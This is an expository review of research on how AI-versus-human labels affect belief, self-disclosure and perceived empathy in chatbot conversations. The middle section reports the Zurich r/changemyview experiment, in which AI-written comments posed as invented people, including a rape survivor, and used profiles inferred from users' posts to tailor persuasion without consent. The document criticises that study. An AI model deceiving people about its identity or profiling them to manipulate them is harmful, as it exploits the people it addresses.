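Researchers usually test a label with a *manipulation check*, a question that asks participants what they noticed or believed. Noticing a label is different from believing it, and Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) asked about the two separately in *A Cracked Mirror*. In October 2026, 1,060 American adults each had five three-minute chats with a language model and rated how masculine or feminine it seemed. The researchers told everyone from the start that their partners were AIs, and the chat window displayed "AI agent" throughout.

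At the end, 89.4% of participants recalled that the researchers had described their partner as an AI. When asked what they thought the partner really was, 90.2% said an AI, 7.6% couldn't tell and 2.2% said a human. So about one in ten did not firmly accept a label that was true and always visible.

At least two things could explain the doubters. The models were told to chat as much like a human as possible, and this may have worked. But Fadaei and colleagues also asked participants what they thought their partner was "based on your interaction" and offered "a human participant" as an answer. Someone who had never doubted the label might take this as a hint that the researchers had tricked them. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone in the main experiment saw the same label. The researchers tried AI, human and unspecified labels in a pilot with only 53 usable participants,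 but kept just the AI label for the main study.

Asking earlier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If experimenters ask in the middle of a conversation whether the partner might be an AI, they give participants the idea before measuring the outcome. If they wait until the end, the answer may depend on how the conversation went. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this trade-off in general terms. To detect suspicion caused by the question, experimenters can ask a random half of participants before the outcome measure and the other half after it. If the two halves differ on the outcome, the question itself has had an effect. An open question, such as "How would you describe your partner?", suggests less than a list of possible identities.

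Remembering a label is also an imperfect measure of believing it. Among the people to whom Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed no label, 29.5% remembered seeing an AI label, presumably because they knew they had talked to an AI and inferred that somebody must have told them. A participant can therefore pass a recall check without having noticed the label, or remember the label and think it is a lie.

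### Why dropping the doubters can create an effect

Dropping participants who did not believe the label can bias the comparison, even though the label is unlikely to have worked on them. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the label can influence who passes a manipulation check, so dropping those who fail can make the groups different again. Aronow and colleagues found 59 articles and 36 dissertations in which researchers dropped participants after a manipulation check or a similar question, and they argue that researchers should generally avoid doing so.

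Suppose that 200 people read the same message, 100 told that a human wrote it and 100 told that an AI did, and that this label has no effect on persuasion. In each group, ten readers find the message mechanical and don't change their opinion, while the other 90 move by 10 points. Both groups therefore move by 9 points on average. Suppose also that the ten unmoved readers under the human label decide that an AI must have written the message. They fail the check and the experimenter drops them, which raises that group's average to 10. The ten unmoved readers under the AI label believe it and stay in, so their group's average remains 9. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the AI label reduces persuasion by one point.

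Dropping participants who didn't believe their label may have distorted the result of the policy-message experiment. It removed 29 people from the AI-label group and 57 from the human-label group. The difference between the labels grew from −1.04 points to −1.82, and its p-value fell from 0.27 to 0.063. The difference may have grown partly because the label had a stronger effect on those who believed it. If 89% to 95% of people accept a label and it acts only through belief, removing the others should increase the effect by something like a tenth or a fifth, but it grew by three quarters. The change in who remained could explain the additional increase, and so could chance. The researchers planned both analyses in advance and reported the one with all participants first, which is the better guide.

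Excluding participants who fail the check can bias the comparison even when both groups fail at the same rate. Ten people may reject a human label because they distrust the experimenter, while ten others reject an AI label because the conversation seemed too good for a machine. Excluding them removes different kinds of people from each group. The resulting bias can hide an effect as well as create one. When Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on support for using nuclear weapons, they found stronger results with all participants included than the original study had reported after excluding those who failed the check.

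The safest approach is to keep everyone in the analysis and report the label effect together with the share who believed the label. Researchers who want the effect among people who would believe either label can calculate a best and a worst case. In the policy-message experiment, about 11% of those who accepted the AI label could be people who would have rejected the human one. Because nobody knows which people these are, the analyst calculates the result once without the most persuaded 11% and once without the least persuaded 11%, does the equivalent in the other group, and reports the range. This range widens as more people fail the check and can be too wide to be useful.

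Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, propose asking three check questions instead of one. An inattentive person may pass a single check by luck, and someone who took in the treatment may misread the question and fail it. If errors on the three checks are independent, researchers can use how often the answers agree to estimate each check's error rate and the share of people who took in the treatment. Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an experiment that gave people tips for spotting false news. About 82% of participants passed each of the three comprehension questions, but only 66% passed all three. The estimated share who had taken in the tips was higher than 66%, so requiring a perfect score excluded some people who understood them.

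The method is harder to apply to a label. Errors in the answers to three versions of "Was your partner an AI?" would not be independent, because someone who suspects a trick will probably give the same answer to each. The method also assumes that the label has no effect, on average, on people who would never believe it. That is weaker than assuming that the recorded answer captures everything the label does, but it could still fail if the label irritates those people.

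### When the partner gives the label away

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, slow replies from the hidden human can make participants doubt that they are talking to an AI. Yan and colleagues found that participants were less likely to take a teammate for an AI if the teammate took longer to reply. An increase of one standard deviation in the average delay reduced the odds by about a fifth. When a study presents an AI as human, replies that come too quickly can make the human label less believable. Jones and Bergen delayed each AI reply according to its length and the length of the message before it.

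Experimenters can detect this failure by recording reply times and checking whether participants believe the label less when replies are slower. They can also compare transcripts between labels to see whether the partner behaved differently. Hiding the label from the partner, as Vu and colleagues eventually did with their tutor, is easier when the partner is software. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's server never received the participant's group assignment, so the chatbot could not adapt to the label.

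How convincing a performance is depends on what participants expect from an AI. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be polite, as modern chatbots are. Jones and Bergen point out that results may change quickly as people's expectations change. The same caution applies to the policy-message experiment, which recorded how Americans responded to the idea of an expert AI in 2024. Someone who accepts an AI label in December 2026 may be picturing a very different machine from someone who accepted one then.

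Two people who see the same label can understand it differently. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted the labelled headlines because they assumed an AI had done all the work. A reader who thought a journalist had used an AI to tidy up a draft would also have believed the label, but would have had a different view of who was responsible. The usual check doesn't detect this difference because both readers would answer "AI". Experimenters have to ask participants what they think the AI did, or state on the label what it did.

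### The ethics of deceiving participants

Truthfully telling participants that their partner is an AI can only change the minds of those who would otherwise be unsure or mistaken, and with a typical chatbot there may be hardly any. This is one reason researchers lie to participants. To produce a large difference in belief, they have to tell some participants that a chatbot is a person or that a person is a chatbot.

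The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's expected value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. If researchers can reasonably expect a study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, they may not deceive people about it. Researchers must also explain the deception to participants as early as feasible (*debriefing*) and let them withdraw their data.

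Debriefing corrects the false belief, but participants can't take back what they confided to a chatbot introduced as human, and learning the truth may be the most upsetting part of the study. Debriefing also affects later research, because online panels reuse participants, and those who have learned that one label was false have good reason to doubt the next. Experimental economists largely avoid deception for this reason. Researchers can instead ask participants to consent to not knowing, as in a Turing test, where they know that one partner is a machine but not which. This is fairer to participants, but it makes them suspicious throughout, so it can't show how people respond when they never wonder whether their partner is a machine.

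From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, which gave the researchers a measure of influence. Neither the users nor the volunteer moderators knew about the experiment. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the argument could be tailored to them. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators informed the forum in April 2025.

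The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and apologized. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify this, because malicious groups could already do the same in secret. They also argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. They said that a researcher had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful, and that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project.

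The moderators objected that people had come to the forum to talk to other people and had never agreed to be research subjects. They also objected that the team had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the ethics committee. The university said the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

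The argument about realism has some merit, since users who expected AI comments would have read them differently. But it justifies at most not disclosing the AI. It doesn't justify having the AI pose as a rape survivor, and reading such a comment before posting it doesn't help the real survivors who reply to it. Yan and colleagues showed that researchers can also study undisclosed AIs among people who have signed up for an experiment, although they know that someone is observing them.

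The experiment also showed less than its defence suggests. In a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. But the team never varied the label, so the experiment could not measure a label effect. The comparison does not isolate a content effect either, because the AI could invent experiences to suit its argument, while honest users were limited to their own. The draft noted that no user had raised concerns that the accounts might be using AI. But the researchers never asked users what they believed, and the forum's rules forbid people to accuse each other of using AI, so users who suspected it had good reason not to say so.

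## Do people reveal more about themselves when they think no human is listening?

People have reasons to tell a machine more than they would tell a person, and reasons to tell it less. A person may think less of someone who admits to a drinking problem, while a machine seems unable to judge them, so people who fear being judged should be more open with an AI. But people also confide because they want somebody to understand and care, and if an AI can't do that, they have less reason to tell it anything. The label effect on *self-disclosure* (what people reveal about themselves in conversation) combines these two influences, so an effect of zero could mean that neither matters or that they cancel out.

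Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people to recall an emotional experience from the past month and rate what it would be like to share it with an AI chatbot and with a human. On average, participants expected the human to be more judgmental (d = 0.71, where d is the difference in standard deviations) but also more supportive (d = 0.43). When they had to choose between an AI and a stranger, 63% to 76% chose the AI, depending on the study.

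The averages combine two groups with quite different expectations. Those who chose the AI expected a human to be much more judgmental than an AI and hardly any more supportive, while those who chose the human expected a human to be far more supportive and no more judgmental. An AI label might therefore make some people open up and others hold back.

These expectations were also partly wrong. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned many of the participants to chat by text for five minutes with either a human or an AI, both instructed to be supportive. People who talked to a human rated that person 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, nearly the entire 1.32-point gap they had expected between humans and AI. People who talked to an AI found it 1.07 points more supportive than expected. Fear of judgment and doubts about whether an AI can care may therefore matter most before people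 have seen how their partner responds.

### The virtual interviewer

The best-known experiment on fear of judgment dates from 2014. Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with an animated woman on a screen. She first asked participants where they came from, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally about happier subjects, such as what they were most proud of. She also nodded, smiled and offered sympathy.

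Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) used a crossed design in *It's Only a Computer*. In some sessions software chose the interviewer's questions and responses from a fixed library, and in others a hidden operator chose them. Independently of this, the experimenters told some participants that the interviewer used artificial intelligence, and told others that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room, who could see and hear them, would hold the conversation through her.

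Participants who thought they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a human was operating it, averaging 16.5 against 18.6 (p = 0.03). They also scored lower on impression management, the tendency to present oneself in a flattering light (56.3 against 59.8, p = 0.05). Whether a human was actually operating the system made no detectable difference to either score, although participants found it easier to use when a human was secretly running it. Gratch and colleagues report the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but their test statistic implies about 0.4.

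These questionnaires measure how safe people felt, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of what people revealed. The team's journal article, which Hatmaker covered in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, added two measures that did not rely on self-report. Participants who thought software was in control showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The observers' ratings come closer to measuring self-disclosure, though someone can seem willing to talk without admitting anything new.

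The conference paper's analysis also dropped everyone who failed the manipulation check, along with sessions in which the operator learned the label or the software broke down. That left 154 of the 239 participants. Judging by the numbers, about a quarter failed the check. Dropping them could have biased the comparison, for instance if the more relaxed participants under the human label were the ones who doubted that anybody was watching.

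The human label also led participants to believe that an unseen stranger was in the next room. One participant complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment therefore can't show whether people hold back because they are talking to a human or because a human is watching. Lucas told USC Today, the university's news site, that people will admit different things in person and anonymously, an explanation that has more to do with the observer.

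If fear of judgment explains the effect, the effect should be largest in people who especially fear being judged. Kang and Gratch (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, concluded that virtual humans can draw more self-disclosure from socially anxious people than real interviewers can. This is consistent with that prediction, but virtual humans also look and behave differently from real interviewers, so the result can't be attributed to the label alone. The advantage may not last. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which people who repeatedly used a virtual human described themselves in increasingly flattering terms, while people who used a text system became less flattering about themselves.

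### A hidden human labelled as a chatbot

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeffrey Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether confiding in a chatbot does people as much good as confiding in a person. No chatbot of the time could respond well to someone's troubles, so they ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which every participant chatted with a human but some were told that their partner was a chatbot. The team also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their feelings about something that concerned them or their schedule for the day.

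In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho reports that people who had talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their partner afterwards than those who had gone through their schedule. The benefit was about the same whether the partner was labelled a chatbot or a person. Participants also disclosed as much to a supposed chatbot as to a supposed person.

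The study was small, however. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a later article on companion chatbots, gives the sample as 98, or roughly 49 people per label. Even with identical averages for the two labels, the 95% interval for the difference would have run from about −0.4 to +0.4 standard deviations. The study could therefore have missed a label effect as large as the one on fear in the virtual-interviewer study. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that the label has no effect.

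The hidden humans also made the "chatbot" more fluent than any real chatbot was in 2018, so in that respect the study's conversations were closer to those people have with today's models. But participants probably pictured something much cruder when they heard "chatbot".

Ho's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions*, describes a further experiment that varied both the label and whether the partner validated or dismissed what participants said. Participants' immediate reactions depended on the type of reply and not on the label, but their disclosure behavior and later well-being did depend on the label. So people may react to a reply in the same way under both labels but differ in what they reveal afterward.

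### A chatbot called Sam

In a more recent experiment, people wrote more when a chatbot was introduced as human. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) published it as *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, and Dolan (2025) covered it for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*.

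Guy Laban told Dolan that in his earlier work people had tended to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) draws on three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which a person, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker each asked personal questions. The three partners differed in body and voice as well as in whether they were human. The new study removed the differences in body and voice by using text.

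Each of the study's 22 participants had two conversations with the same scripted chatbot about everyday personal matters: health, work, social life and goals. The experimenters introduced the chatbot as "Chatbot D12" in one conversation and as "Sam", a human research assistant, in the other. They counted participants' words, used software to score the emotional tone of the answers, and asked participants to rate comfort, friendliness, trust, and how far the partner seemed able to act and feel.

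Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. But their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. They gave Sam and D12 similar ratings for trust and for the interaction as a whole.

Most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots, so Dolan's opening line, that people share more when they *believe* they are talking to a human, goes beyond the evidence. Laban concluded that the introduction itself produced the effect. That is possible, because a name like Sam may prompt ordinary social habits, as Nass and Reeves would have predicted. But someone who thinks Sam is probably a bot may still write a proper answer in case a research assistant is reading it. Every participant also met both partners, so they could see what the experimenters were comparing,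 and some may have behaved as they thought the experimenters wanted.

### Why the results conflict

The findings might conflict because the topics differed. Fear of judgment should matter more for a question about drug use than for one about weekend plans. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more on computerized questionnaires than with traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatized matters. The difference in topics would explain why the AI label reduced fear in a health interview, while people gave longer answers about everyday life under the human label.

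A label-swap experiment with a much more sensitive question fits this pattern less well. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) had 373 people imagine a mental health consultation and gave them all the same dialogue, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group saw it as a chat with a medical bot, another saw it as a chat with a doctor, and a third imagined talking to a doctor face to face. Average willingness to disclose was 3.85 for the bot, 4.23 for the doctor on the screen and 4.78 for the doctor in person.

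Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people were less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to humans, but only the comparison with the face-to-face doctor was significant, and that comparison changes the medium as well as the partner. The difference between the bot and the doctor on the screen was 0.37 points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.83. Participants may also not have believed the labels. On a seven-point scale, agreement that they had chatted with a "machine-based agent" averaged 5.12 among people who saw the doctor on the screen and 5.92 among those who saw the bot. Some may have agreed because the chat took place on a phone, but others may have doubted that the doctor was human. The study still doesn't support fear of judgment as an explanation, since people did not expect to feel less inhibited with the bot.

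In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), 178 people answered questions from a chatbot with a human-like figure, a robot-like figure or no figure. People gave the human-like chatbot deeper answers only when it asked about their greatest fear, although fear of judgment alone would predict the opposite. This was one of several questions, so the difference could be chance, and looking human is not the same as being labelled human.

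How much people disclose may depend more on who will learn the answer, and when, than on the topic. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which respondents write their answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope, so the interviewer doesn't see it. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read the sheet later. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) found that soldiers back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms to an automated virtual interviewer than on the official health form, which goes into their military record. They also reported more to the virtual interviewer than on an anonymous version of the form, so the record was not the only thing holding them back.

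The virtual-interviewer experiment removed an observer when it changed the label from human to AI. Alsaad and colleagues replaced a doctor, who has a duty of confidentiality and can offer treatment, with a bot whose owner was unknown. Their participants might have held back from the bot because they feared where their answers would go. Alsaad and colleagues suggest distrust as an explanation but did not measure trust. Beliefs about confidentiality also differ between people. In the surveys by Shi and colleagues, respondents thought that whichever they chose, AI or human, was the more confidential.

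To separate the effect of the partner from that of the audience, experimenters could tell participants that they are talking to either an AI or a human, then tell half of each group that nobody else will read the conversation and the other half that a researcher will. If people are more open with a supposed AI only when no researcher will read the conversation, the effect comes from having no human reader. If they are more open even when a researcher will read everything, they must mind being judged during the conversation itself.

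The partner's own openness can also change what people reveal. In the closeness experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, the AI label shortened replies without changing the share of personal words, but the partner's answers slightly affected that share. Among participants who all thought they were talking to a human, the score was 34.8 for those who read the AI's more revealing answers and 33.3 for those who read the human ones (p = 0.049). This small content effect suggests that people may confide different things to a partner who only asks questions, like the virtual interviewer, than to one who also shares personal things.

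Personal disclosures from a machine may also sound false. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 students talk to a scripted AI counsellor that revealed nothing, a little or a lot about its own supposed experiences. Students felt closest to a machine-looking counsellor when it revealed a little, but their ratings of a human-looking one generally rose the more it revealed. Jang and colleagues did not measure what the students disclosed, so we don't know whether they would have confided less in a machine-looking counsellor that revealed a lot.

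The choice of measure explains part of the conflict, because the same conversation can score high on one measure and low on another. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and more emotional ones to D12. The results from Kleinert and colleagues also depend on the measure. The average share of personal words was the same under both labels, but multiplying it by the average reply length gives roughly 62 personal words under the AI label and 68 under the human label, or about 8% fewer for the "AI". Neither the share nor the total measures how much a reply reveals.

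Willingness and comfort are less direct measures of disclosure than what people actually say. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 people interviewed by an AI said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was observing or evaluating them. But some participants gave shallower answers because they had no human listener to engage, so the absence of a human may have both encouraged and discouraged disclosure. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) found that most respondents were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as money and crime with an AI interviewer as with a human, but none in the first of its two survey waves and only six in the second were more comfortable with the AI. In *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, participants rated their self-disclosure as equally intimate whether the partner was a human or a chatbot.

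A better measure would compare what people say with what they could have said. Experimenters could ask participants in advance, on an anonymous form, which sensitive facts on a list apply to them, then count how many of those facts come up when the partner asks. This would distinguish people who hold something back from people who have nothing to tell.

### What this means for privacy

People can feel safe from judgment without their information being safe. In the virtual-interviewer experiment, hidden operators ran 57 of the 154 sessions in the final analysis, and participants in some of those sessions were told they were talking to an AI, so they believed no human was listening when one was. Users of a commercial chatbot may make a similar mistake if they assume that nobody will read the conversation later because no other person is taking part in it. Employees, hackers or a court might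 still see what they wrote.

Some users seem comfortable sharing personal information because they think no human is listening. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a health app with a diary, participants knew they were writing to a machine and still wrote about anxiety, stress and the death of a relative. One felt comfortable doing so "because it is not an actual person". The study had no group who thought a human would read their diary, so it can't show that the AI made participants more open.

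Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is therefore a poor substitute for a privacy warning, and may even reassure those with something embarrassing to say. A service that wants users to judge the privacy risk correctly has to tell them who can read the conversation, how long the company keeps it and what the company may use it for.

Presenting an AI as human creates a different risk. Kleinert and colleagues warn that criminals and companies could use false closeness to obtain personal data. If the result with Sam holds up in larger samples, a human name and introduction could also draw longer answers from users who suspect they are talking to a machine. A company might then collect more information even if it fooled few of its users.

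## Why does the same supportive message feel weaker when it is labelled AI?

People who confide a problem usually hope to feel what psychologists call *heard*, the sense that another person understands, validates and values them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) ran an early crossed experiment with a language model, reported in *AI can help people feel heard*, to find out how much of this feeling comes from what the reply says and how much from who people believe wrote it.

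### Feeling heard by a stranger or by Bing

The team recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to record a description of a complicated situation in their lives. One participant was nursing a partner after a car accident, and another couldn't decide whether to repair a truck or buy a new one. About half received a reply from another participant, whom the team had asked to make them feel understood. The others received a reply of similar length from Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat. Regardless of the true source, the team told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from Bing Chat. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much the reply made them feel, for example, understood, accepted and cared for.

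cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course, repeats the analysis with the team's public data on 455 people. Its results imply roughly these averages:

| | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human words** | 5.5 | 4.8 | −0.7 |
| **AI words** | 6.1 | 5.4 | −0.7 |
| **Content effect** | +0.6 | +0.6 | |

On average, the AI's words made people feel about 0.44 standard deviations more heard, and the AI label made them feel 0.49 less heard. Among participants who saw true labels, those with a reply from Bing felt 0.08 standard deviations less heard than those with a reply from a person, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval −0.34 to 0.20). The two opposite effects nearly cancelled, as in the closeness experiment by Kleinert and colleagues. Here, though, the interaction between source and label was close to zero (p = 0.94), so the AI label reduced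 how heard people felt by about the same amount whether a person or the AI wrote the reply.

Yin and colleagues then asked outside raters what the replies contained. The raters found more emotional support in Bing's replies than in the human ones (5.8 against 4.6) but less practical advice (3.3 against 4.3). *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, by Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, suggests that language models do well because they consistently follow a template that people like, which includes validating feelings and paraphrasing. Bing's replies fit this description. In seven of the ten that cjleelab reprints, Bing tells the person that they "deserve" something, such as happiness or peace of mind. The human replies came from untrained strangers, so the AI's advantage over them is little evidence of how it would compare with a friend or a therapist.

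The AI label lowered some ratings more than others. It reduced the connection participants felt to the responder by 0.93 points, but the rated accuracy of the reply by only 0.32. For replies that Bing had actually written, the drop in rated accuracy was not significant (p = 0.18). So participants largely accepted that Bing had understood their problem, but still felt less connected to Bing.

The label also mattered less to people who liked Bing Chat. Participants rated their attitude to it on a scale from −3 to 3. For someone with a neutral attitude, the AI label lowered ratings of feeling heard by about 0.9 points, while for someone who rated it +2, the label made almost no difference. In the data file, the attitude question comes after the ratings of the reply. If participants answered in that order, some may have rated Bing highly because a reply labelled as Bing's had just comforted them,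 so the result doesn't establish that the penalty will vanish once people warm to AI.

### Care loses more than understanding

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and got a reply written by a language model but labelled as human or AI. They found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect persisted when the researchers varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the model that wrote them.

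In the first of these studies, participants waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote the answer. The AI label lowered rated empathy by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of GPT-4. Zhao recruited 348 people and analysed 272, excluding the rest mainly because they failed an attention check. The label effect was 0.47 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. Given the sample size, the uncertainty range is roughly 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations, which includes the original 0.34, so the replication supports the original result but doesn't show that the penalty has grown.

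Researchers often divide empathy into a cognitive part (understanding what someone feels), an affective part (sharing the feeling) and a motivational part (caring about their welfare). Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing and care. In the replication, Zhao found a clear label effect on ratings of affective and motivational empathy, but not on cognitive empathy (p = 0.078). Similarly, in the Bing study, the label reduced connection much more than accuracy. Any explanation of the label effect has to account for these differences between measures.

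Some participants who saw a human label suspected that the human had used an AI. Rubin and colleagues found that the more AI help these participants suspected, the less empathy and support they perceived. Zhao reports no significant effect of suspicion, but Zhao tested whether suspicion mattered more under the human label than under the AI label, where the question was about help from a human. Zhao's coefficients imply that under the human label alone, perceived empathy was about 0.3 points lower for each standard deviation of suspicion, with an interval for the effect from about −0.6 to just below zero, which agrees with Rubin and colleagues' finding.

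Participants were not randomly assigned to suspect AI help, however. Some may have suspected it because they already found the reply hollow. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) avoids this problem with an experiment that states the AI's involvement on the label. Labelling advice as coming from a human and an AI together lowered its empathy ratings as much as labelling it as coming from an AI alone.

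Participants were also willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. This is better evidence that people value a human response than a rating is, because a long wait is inconvenient. But it measures what they expect from the reply before they have read it.

### People choose humans but rate the AI higher

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to tell their father how much they cared and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they drew a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from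 their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received replies to one or two of them.

Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time across the studies, but they rated the AI's replies higher. The difference was about 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when the human replies came from undergraduate research assistants. It was about 0.2 when they came from trained crisis responders and from amateurs whose replies had stood out as highly empathic. In the study of people's own situations, it was about 0.26.

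Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, but the preference for humans was mild. With no preference, people would have chosen the human deck half the time, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. People also rated only the replies they had asked for. Someone who chose the AI for a problem at work and a human for a bereavement was rating the AI on the kind of problem they thought it suited. The comparison in the fourth study leaves out people who never chose the AI, who might have rated it lower.

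Every label was true, so the AI's higher ratings reflect both what it wrote and how it was labelled. The advantage of the AI's words seems to have outweighed any loss from its label, whereas with Bing, around 2023, the two roughly cancelled out. Wenger and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4o, which may explain the difference, but they also used different human writers and let people choose.

People might prefer an AI when they have to tell somebody something and a human when they want a response, though nobody has tested this directly. This could explain why the preference for a human seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, whose participants mostly chose an AI over a stranger. Those participants were choosing whom to confide in, and many feared that a stranger would judge them. Participants in the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues had nothing to confess, because the situations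 were imaginary. In the fourth, they had already written down their experience when they chose who should answer it.

### How consistent are the two effects?

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. The individual experiments suggest both effects are small to moderate. The table shows effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers favor AI words or the AI label.

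| Study | Who rated the text | Outcome | Content effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | the recipient | feeling heard | +0.44 | −0.49 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | the recipient | empathy | not tested | −0.34 |
| Zhao | the recipient | empathy | not tested | −0.47 |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 1 | an outside reader | quality | +0.41 | about −0.15 |
| Festor and colleagues, experiment 2 | an outside reader | quality | +0.53 | −0.26 |

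The last two rows come from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). Festor and colleagues showed readers advice to a friend facing a breakup, written by people or by GPT-4, with a true or false label. Readers rated GPT-4's advice higher on quality, understanding and care regardless of the label. In the first experiment, the label had no significant effect on any measure. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have got used to AI-written text and no longer rate it lower.

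Their first experiment is weak evidence for that. They counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.01, and the label effect on quality had a p-value of 0.038. Readers did give lower average ratings under the AI label than under the human label on all four measures, for both human and GPT-4 texts. The team also dropped 288 of the 931 participants because they couldn't recall their instructions. If the groups started out equal in size, this removed roughly 14% of those with an AI label, 30% of those with a human label and half of those with no label. Unequal losses like these can create or hide an effect. In the second experiment, the label appeared on every page with an icon, fewer people failed the recall check, and the AI label significantly lowered ratings of quality and of emotional sharing.

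The readers in this study were also judging advice meant for somebody else. A person who has just described their own trouble may care more about whether anyone is really sorry for them. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) also asked outsiders, who rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders even when they knew who had written each reply. These studies may therefore measure the quality of the text more than how it feels to receive it. Festor and colleagues also picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human, which may have given their readers less to dislike.

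The first experiment included a group that saw no label, which helps show whether an AI label lowers ratings or a human label raises them. The other studies leave this open. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 for quality under the human label, 4.08 without a label and 3.91 under the AI label. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the AI label, but the comparison is uncertain because the unlabelled group lost many participants.

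A notice on an ordinary chatbot differs from these labels because the chatbot's users already know it is an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested such a notice on an AI that tends to agree with its users. A basic statement that the system was an AI changed none of its ratings, and even explicit warnings about its flattery did not make people feel less understood or cared for. The penalty in the experiments with Bing and GPT-4 came from comparing an AI with a supposed human, so it doesn't show that chatbots would feel warmer without a notice.

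### Effort, sincerity and low expectations

One explanation for the penalty is that people value empathy partly for the effort it takes to give. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* offers this as the main reason, noting that a friend who sits through a difficult conversation spends time and emotional energy, which a chatbot does not. If this is right, familiarity with AI should not reduce the penalty, because people who have often watched a chatbot produce a page of sympathy in seconds know how little effort it takes.

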